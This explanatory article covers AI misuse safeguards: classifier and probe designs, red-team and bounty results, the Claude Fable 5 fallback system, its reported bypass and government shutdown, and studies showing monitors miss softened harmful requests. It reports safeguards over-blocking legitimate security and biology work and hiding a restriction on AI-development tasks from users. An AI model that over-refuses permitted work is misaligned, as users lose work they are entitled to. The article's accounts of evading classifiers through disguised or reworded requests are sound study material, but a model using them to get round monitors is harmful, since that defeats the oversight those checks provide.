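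Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier, but they found them faster, in 33 hours on average. No attack submitted to the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

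### Probes on the model's own activations

In the arithmetic above, 100 of the cascade's 130 units go on the first check. To reduce that cost, Cunningham and colleagues turned to numbers that Claude computes anyway. As a language model processes each token, its successive layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token and then discards. A linear probe is a simple formula that takes the activations and estimates whether the exchange is harmful:

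*p*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, and *W* is a list of weights of the same length. The product *W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ is the sum of each activation times its weight, and *b* is a constant added to this sum. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding values of *W* and *b* that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

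Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation, and one alarm is enough to interrupt the answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores, before applying σ, over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens:

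*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) · Σ (*W*ᵀ*ψ*ₜ₋ₖ + *b*), summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10. On its own, the token scoring 10 would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over the window is about −3.1, which gives 4%. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is 3 and the probability is 95%. Averaging therefore prevents an isolated spike from raising an alarm but still detects a sustained signal. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

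Training was also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge it token by token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*), where *z̄*ₜ is the average score at that token and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. They used *τ* = 1, so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The probe can then treat the shared opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the training error, whereas a confident false alarm adds a lot.

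The best probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did almost as well as the large classifier from the cascade, with both set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chats, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the large and small classifiers. The probe's scores matched the large classifier's less closely than the small classifier's scores did, so the probe and the large classifier were less likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixture of the two scores on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

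The final version, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. The two then decide together:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a similar system that Google developed against cyberattacks. A probe classifies the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and the system sends only uncertain ones to a larger model. When the larger model judged about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers also found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. New probe designs improved results on long texts, but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

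### Four versions compared

The table shows Anthropic's results for the older design and its three successors. Computing cost is relative to the older design.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
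| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in extra computing is the best supported of these results. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first usable version. With so small an increase, a provider has little financial reason to leave the classifiers off.

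The evidence on security is weaker because the counts are so small. Red-teamers sent the final version about 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, that many queries would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in almost a million queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. Security therefore probably improved, but the ranking among the newer versions is uncertain. Testing conditions also differed. For the last two versions, Anthropic gave red-teamers sample questions with the checklists and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have made the attacks better.

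Refusals fell less than Anthropic's publicity suggests. Anthropic reported an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with classifiers trained only on chemical weapons. A closer comparison, using figures from the table, shows a drop of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final version also refused more than the two before it.

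In January 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. By May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) had reported an attack that got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier then in use, depending on the Claude model. The attack reduced the model's capabilities by less than 5%, so an attacker who found it would have avoided the bad advice that earlier jailbreaks produced.

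### Why most alarms are false

A refusal rate of 0.05% is low, but it is much higher than the share of exchanges that are harmful. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. This scenario is invented, but the 95% is close to the rate Anthropic measured on synthetic attacks, and the 0.05% is close to the rate it measured on real traffic.

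| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 alarms, or 1.9%, are true. In general, if a share *q* of exchanges is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *s* of the harmful ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the proportion of true alarms is

*q* · *s* / (*q* · *s* + (1 − *q*) · *f*)

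Catching more harmful exchanges hardly changes the proportion of alarms that are true. Even if the classifier caught all 100, 98% of its alarms would be false. Halving the false alarms would roughly double the proportion of true ones, to 3.7%. For half of the alarms to be true, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges, compared with one in 2,000 here. If misuse were a hundred times as common, about two thirds of the alarms would be true even with the present classifier.

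Blocking 5,095 answers to stop 95 dangerous ones is worthwhile when the subject is nerve gas, since most of the 5,000 honest users lose only one answer. Banning every flagged user would punish about 50 innocent people for each guilty one, so a ban should require more evidence than a single flag.

Repeated flags provide some of that evidence, but less than they would if false alarms were random. In that case, an honest user with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm and about a 0.002% chance of three or more. But a toxicologist may set off the classifier every day by doing her job, so counting flags would single out professionals whose work resembles misuse. Anthropic lets some organisations use its models without these blocks after checking who they are, what they do and how well they protect information. It also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards,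 when no user is waiting for an answer, to look for jailbreak attempts.

The rate of false alarms also depends on what the rules restrict, so the 0.05% figure applies only to one set of rules on one model. Claude Fable 5, for example, first came with much broader restrictions on biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut the resulting interventions by about 85%.

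### Outside the tests

The published tests are almost entirely about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover fraud, stalking or the man who wants to lock a dentist's patient records. The constitution for the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers listed ransomware among the subjects they should let through, so that they would learn to react only to chemical weapons. Claude's own training had to make it refuse to write the ransom program. Extending the classifiers to such subjects would be harder, because honest requests for code or security advice are far more common than honest requests that resemble work on nerve gas.

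Anthropic also designed the classifiers, chose the questions, paid the red-teamers and built the automatic graders. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers in the 2025 bounty programme earned points from the graders for their length, and were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers. Such grading errors make the classifiers look weaker than they are. Relying on bounty hunters makes them look stronger than they are if better-equipped attackers exist, as the footnote about expert red-teamers suggests. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the British government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

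Red-teaming results also apply only while the classifier is running. In the 2025 bounty programme, one apparently universal jailbreak relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger gap, caused by a setting meant for internal use. The setting switched off the blocking classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. It also switched off the recording of flagged exchanges, so the usual reviews could not have caught the problem. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access.

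Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts for dangerous biology. The model flagged 1,197 of them, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public, but said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere.

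## Claude Fable 5: wide blocking, a reported bypass and a government order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released the model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered much more than weapons. They reacted to most questions about biology and chemistry and to a wide range of computer security requests. Three days later, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national.

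Anthropic was cautious because of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave in April 2026 only to a limited group of organisations that protect important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models. On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic also gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity blocks. Anyone who completely defeated those blocks on Fable 5 would therefore have had a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell openly.

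### A weaker model answers instead

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system usually passes it to a weaker model instead of refusing. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the system notified the user of the switch. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers. Anthropic said the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

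The design relies on the idea of uplift, meaning what someone misusing an AI system can do with it that they couldn't do without it. Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so an answer from it gives an attacker nothing new. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A student who asks how a virus enters a cell still gets a good answer rather than a refusal. But the design only works while the weaker model can't complete the high-risk requests, and each new Opus is more capable than the last.

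Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can move the conversation from Fable to Opus. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the flagged request may set off the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. Developers who use the model through their own software have to set up the fallback themselves, or the answer stops. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback.

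Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation or AI development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At the current price of $8 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost less than a cent, but 500,000 of them would cost $4,000. Honest users who set off one of these classifiers by mistake pay too, though Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. It doesn't charge for security requests blocked at this stage.

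### Four classes of request and a safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four classes. In the table, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses one to break in.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water supplies, hiding from security software | Block all of it |
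| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

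The man who wants to lock a dentist's records falls into the first class, so Fable's classifiers should stop him, unlike the chemical-weapons classifiers, which let ransomware through by design. If he tried to talk the dentist into a bank transfer instead, Fable's classifiers wouldn't stop him, because they don't cover fraud without malware.

The second class is the hardest to handle. Companies pay testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, and a tester's requests look like an attacker's. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine either from the text, so at launch Anthropic blocked the testers too.

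It also blocked many requests that it expected to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin, and says that Fable 5 had a much larger one than any earlier model. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above 60. An attacker can get a request that would score 80 past it with a disguise that lowers the score by 25 points, to 55. If the classifier blocks everything above 30, the same disguise fails. The disguise would still work for a request that would otherwise score 50, but that request was probably harmless. The wider margin therefore stops weak jailbreaks, but it also blocks every honest user whose request scores between 30 and 60.

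Before launch, Anthropic had outsiders attack these defences. A bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, such as for help with planning an attack, and the model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker, who would invent his own technique and spread the work over many messages. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak for long tasks in a brief first round of testing, according to Anthropic. In the safety report published with the model, Anthropic described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

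### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government used its power to control exports to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

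Read literally, the order left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. A payment card, an email address or a location doesn't prove nationality, since a German may live in Chicago. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic's identity checks covered only a few uses. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

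On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks to it quickly.

### The dispute over the Amazon report

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and already known. It mentioned the exploit code in a fuller account on 30 June.

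Anthropic argued that the bypass provided no uplift. It gave the same problems to weaker models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only into the safety margin, to do routine defensive work.

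Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and said she was the only outsider to have read the research, went further. She denied that there had been a jailbreak at all and said the researchers had made a simple request, Lyons (2026) reported in The Register. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, attacked the way the government had acted, writing in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* that no good policy comes out just after five on a Friday afternoon.

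The government still had some grounds for concern. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and nobody could be sure that a narrow gap wouldn't lead to a wider one, especially since the AI Security Institute was already making progress. Anthropic's description of the bypass as borderline also fits poorly with its own four classes. Writing exploits falls in the high-risk class, which Fable 5 was supposed to block, but in one case it produced exploit code, even if this gave nobody a new ability.

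The order's scope is harder to defend because it included Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity blocks to bypass. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair important software lost access to it. Anthropic said that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

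The strongest evidence in the dispute is the comparison with weaker models, which favours Anthropic, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. The company also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The Center is a testing body within the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user who tries the technique today may therefore get much the same result from Opus, unless its own safeguards intervene. The new classifier addressed the government's complaint,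 but if Anthropic was right that there was hardly any danger, it can't have made users much safer.

### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, which was part of the trouble. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

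The level comes from adding the scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
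- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

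Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging component. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same discovery now would add no capability, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

By this reasoning, the bypass that shut down Fable 5 would probably be at level 0, which is a reason for some suspicion, since Anthropic wrote the scale only weeks after the shutdown. The moving baseline is also a problem. If several companies release models that can all find a new kind of flaw, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low because an attacker could have used another, yet attackers as a whole are better equipped than they were a year earlier. What one jailbreak adds is the right measure for deciding whether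 to withdraw one model, but it can't show whether the industry's models together are becoming too dangerous.

In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or the new Fable 5.1. Critical severity is level 4 on the draft scale, so the finding does not rule out jailbreaks at other levels.

### Checking the person instead of the request

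If a tester and an attacker send the same request, a provider can tell them apart only by finding out who they are. Anthropic does this by vetting users before giving them access to Mythos, which fully answers requests that Fable passes to Opus.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, whom it chose in consultation with the government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on 1 September, describes two programmes that organisations can apply to. The Cyber Verification Program already gave approved defenders versions of the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer security blocks, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos to it. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, does the same for biologists. It removes only the blocks that hinder professional research, so an approved biologist still can't use the model to write exploits.

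OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, who had already joined it, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that he found Anthropic's version very similar when he applied. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reported that OpenAI restricted an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users. As described above, OpenAI also vets research organisations that want riskier answers in biology.

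Vetting makes punishment more credible. In the invented figures from earlier, the man with the ransom program faced an expected penalty of $1,000. If the provider already knows who he is, the chance of identification rises from 0.2 to 1, which raises the expected penalty to $5,000, the full amount he hoped to gain from the dentist.

But an identity check can't show what a person intends. A passport proves that a tester is who she says she is, and her employer's letter may prove that she works in security. Neither proves that the owner of the system she is about to attack has agreed to it, so the model has only her word for that. When the provider has vetted an organisation, it also depends on that organisation to control which staff use the account, and for what.

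Vetting also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. The security team of a hospital in Oslo would have had to use the public models, even though criminals who target hospitals operate across borders. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners.

Another way to give defenders the model's abilities is to restrict what they can use it for. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. A business can use the product without joining the verification programme, but can't use it to ask the model for anything else.

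### What honest users lost

Security researchers were among the first to complain, objecting within two days of the launch that Fable 5 blocked legitimate defensive work, according to TokenKarma's *Anthropic's Fable Guardrails Are Restricting Security Research*. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). The complaints lasted all summer. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

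Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions is an average over all users, including the many who never ask about biology or security. The safeguards intervened much more often in the blocked subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second-best result of any model, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which put it in 94th place. The safeguards must have intervened on about four questions in ten, though these are exam questions and not requests for help with a weapon.

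Fallback reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so a customer choosing a model on the combined result would have preferred it.

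Users could see these interventions, but Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on work to develop frontier language models, and users weren't notified when it affected their requests. Anthropic disclosed it in the long safety report that accompanied the release. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views, and called the hidden restriction the damaging part. A researcher who gets a poor answer under a hidden restriction can't tell whether the model is incapable or held back, so she may draw the wrong conclusion from her experiment and has no reason to appeal. The restriction now covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips, and users see a notice when a request falls back to Opus 5.

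Anthropic restricted biology more heavily than any other subject, blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. It feared that well-equipped groups, including state weapons programmes, could pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. The two are often hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse, and anyone who makes a live vaccine has to grow the germ it protects against.

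On 7 August, Anthropic announced the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. With advice from outside experts, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier on new examples. A patient could now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test, and a doctor could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so the model was still of little use to professional biologists. The update most helped people whose questions had never carried much risk, which suggests that the first version could have avoided blocking many of them. Anthropic says that refining the classifier before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

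### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic changed the security blocks in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic presented this as a fall in false positives, but part of it came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, though it still may not write exploits for them. Less than three months earlier, the government had shut down Fable 5 over a report in which the model mostly found vulnerabilities.

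Anthropic released the current version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic measured the successive reductions on different products. If they can be combined, there are now about 16 security interventions for every 100 on Fable 5, and about 9 biology fallbacks for every 100 at launch. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

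Fable 5.2 still passes break-in tests, exploit writing and most biology research to weaker models, and Anthropic warns people who do routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default, with the exception described earlier for eligible businesses. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through both of its recently expanded verification programmes.

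The model behind the safeguards has meanwhile become more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a test in which models try to rediscover known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, so an equally broad bypass would now give an attacker more capability. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1 from two months earlier. This capability may be why security requests still fall back to the older Opus 4.8, although biology requests now go to Opus 5.

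## Outside tests of how well the layers hold

Most of the figures so far come from the companies that built the safeguards. Outsiders have also tested them, though often with less access. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done the most testing. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers from the leading companies' systems. Two academic studies from the autumn of 2026 are narrower. One tests whether classifiers, which both studies call monitors, catch the requests that the model fails to refuse. The other tests whether they detect harm that builds up over many steps.

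### A universal jailbreak in every system

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced models. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

But jailbreaks became much harder to find. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. For the first model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as much effort. AISI links such progress to the layers companies had added, including deliberative alignment and Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies blocking known jailbreaks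 faster.

Expert hours measure how long a skilled person takes to find a jailbreak. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the 10-minute jailbreak would have cost $33 and the seven-hour one $1,400. A state weapons programme could easily afford either. An amateur would need skill as well as time, and AISI expects novices to take far longer. But once one person has found a jailbreak, others can use it. The first test took only 10 minutes because someone else had already found and published the jailbreak. If the seven-hour jailbreak leaked, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the company fixed the flaw.

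The hours a tester needs to break a system don't reflect an attacker's risk of getting caught. An attacker who sends suspicious requests for seven hours may be banned before he succeeds, a risk an authorised tester doesn't face. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI treats action against users as a safeguard separate from the model's training and the system that monitors conversations. The hours can also make a system look weaker than it is, because AISI counts an attack as successful if the model complies, even if a novice couldn't use the answer.

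The 40-fold increase comes from a single pair of models, and another team might have needed three hours or fifteen for the second model. Anthropic's paid red-teamers took between 27 and 100 hours to find their best jailbreaks, but their questions and standard of success were different, so those figures don't show that Anthropic's system was stronger.

### Why protection is uneven

AISI found that even among very recent models, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences, and to which of its products get the best ones.

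A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, with how well they had resisted attacks in a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI adds that a capable model can be easier to attack if it can process exchanges that the weaker classifier guarding it can't.

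Protection also varies by subject. AISI often found models much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other purposes. One reason is that companies design some classifiers for a single subject, as Anthropic did with chemical weapons. Another is that a company can block a subject more strictly when few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it. Protection was uneven even within a subject, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

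AISI's newer results concern computer security. In the spring of 2026, a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop, The Decoder reported. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

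According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's safety report on the next model, GPT-5.6, states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for computer security in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. AISI had extensive inside access that an ordinary attacker would lack. Expert hours may become a poorer measure of how difficult an attack is, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

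These tests depend on the companies' consent, because AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Kelly reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that neither company was expected to give AISI its new models to test, and that Anthropic had already declined once within the previous month. OpenAI evidently continued to cooperate to some extent, since AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December. But AISI ran those tests with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do but not how well the safeguards work.

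### Catching what the model would refuse anyway

AISI's headline results are for whole systems, so they don't show how much each layer contributes. Developers usually judge a classifier by the share of harmful requests it catches. But catching a request adds no protection if the model would have refused it anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026), Sripad Karne of Columbia University measured how often classifiers catch harmful requests that the model would answer.

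Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The three versions asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the harmful aim. Claude Opus 5 wrote the new versions, and an older Claude model wrote those that Opus 5 refused to write. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Two people also checked 100 sets of three. One judged that the request had stayed the same in 97% of them, and the other in 100%.

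Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, received every version eight times. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful, so the model was usually giving real help rather than a harmless reply to a vaguer question.

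Four open-weight classifiers then judged the same requests: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI. Each read only the request, and Karne set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The first three columns of figures below cover the indirect versions, and the last covers the 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softer.

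| Classifier | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the classifier did equally well on both groups. All four classifiers did better on the requests that the model refused, where they were least needed. A classifier with a low ratio can still miss many requests. The ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard was close to 1, but it missed 45% of the indirect requests that the model answered. On the direct versions, its ratio rose to 2.0.

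One possible explanation is that the model answers requests on milder subjects while the classifiers react to more serious ones. If so, the ratio should fall to about 1 within a single subject. The next table gives the ratio for the four classifiers combined, again for indirect requests.

| Type of harm | Requests | Share the model answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 79 | 51% | 1.88 |
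| Violence and weapons | 122 | 52% | 1.84 |
| Hate and harassment | 130 | 50% | 1.78 |
| Sexual content | 46 | 37% | 1.54 |
| Fraud and other non-violent crime | 121 | 69% | 1.27 |
| Illegal goods and drugs | 91 | 42% | 1.27 |
| Computer security | 37 | 57% | 1.18 |
| Other | 21 | 57% | 1.13 |

The ratio stayed above 1 for every type of harm, so differences between topics can't fully explain the result. The figures for computer security and "other" are based on few requests. Results also varied between classifiers, and WildGuard did slightly better on the computer security requests that the model answered than on those it refused.

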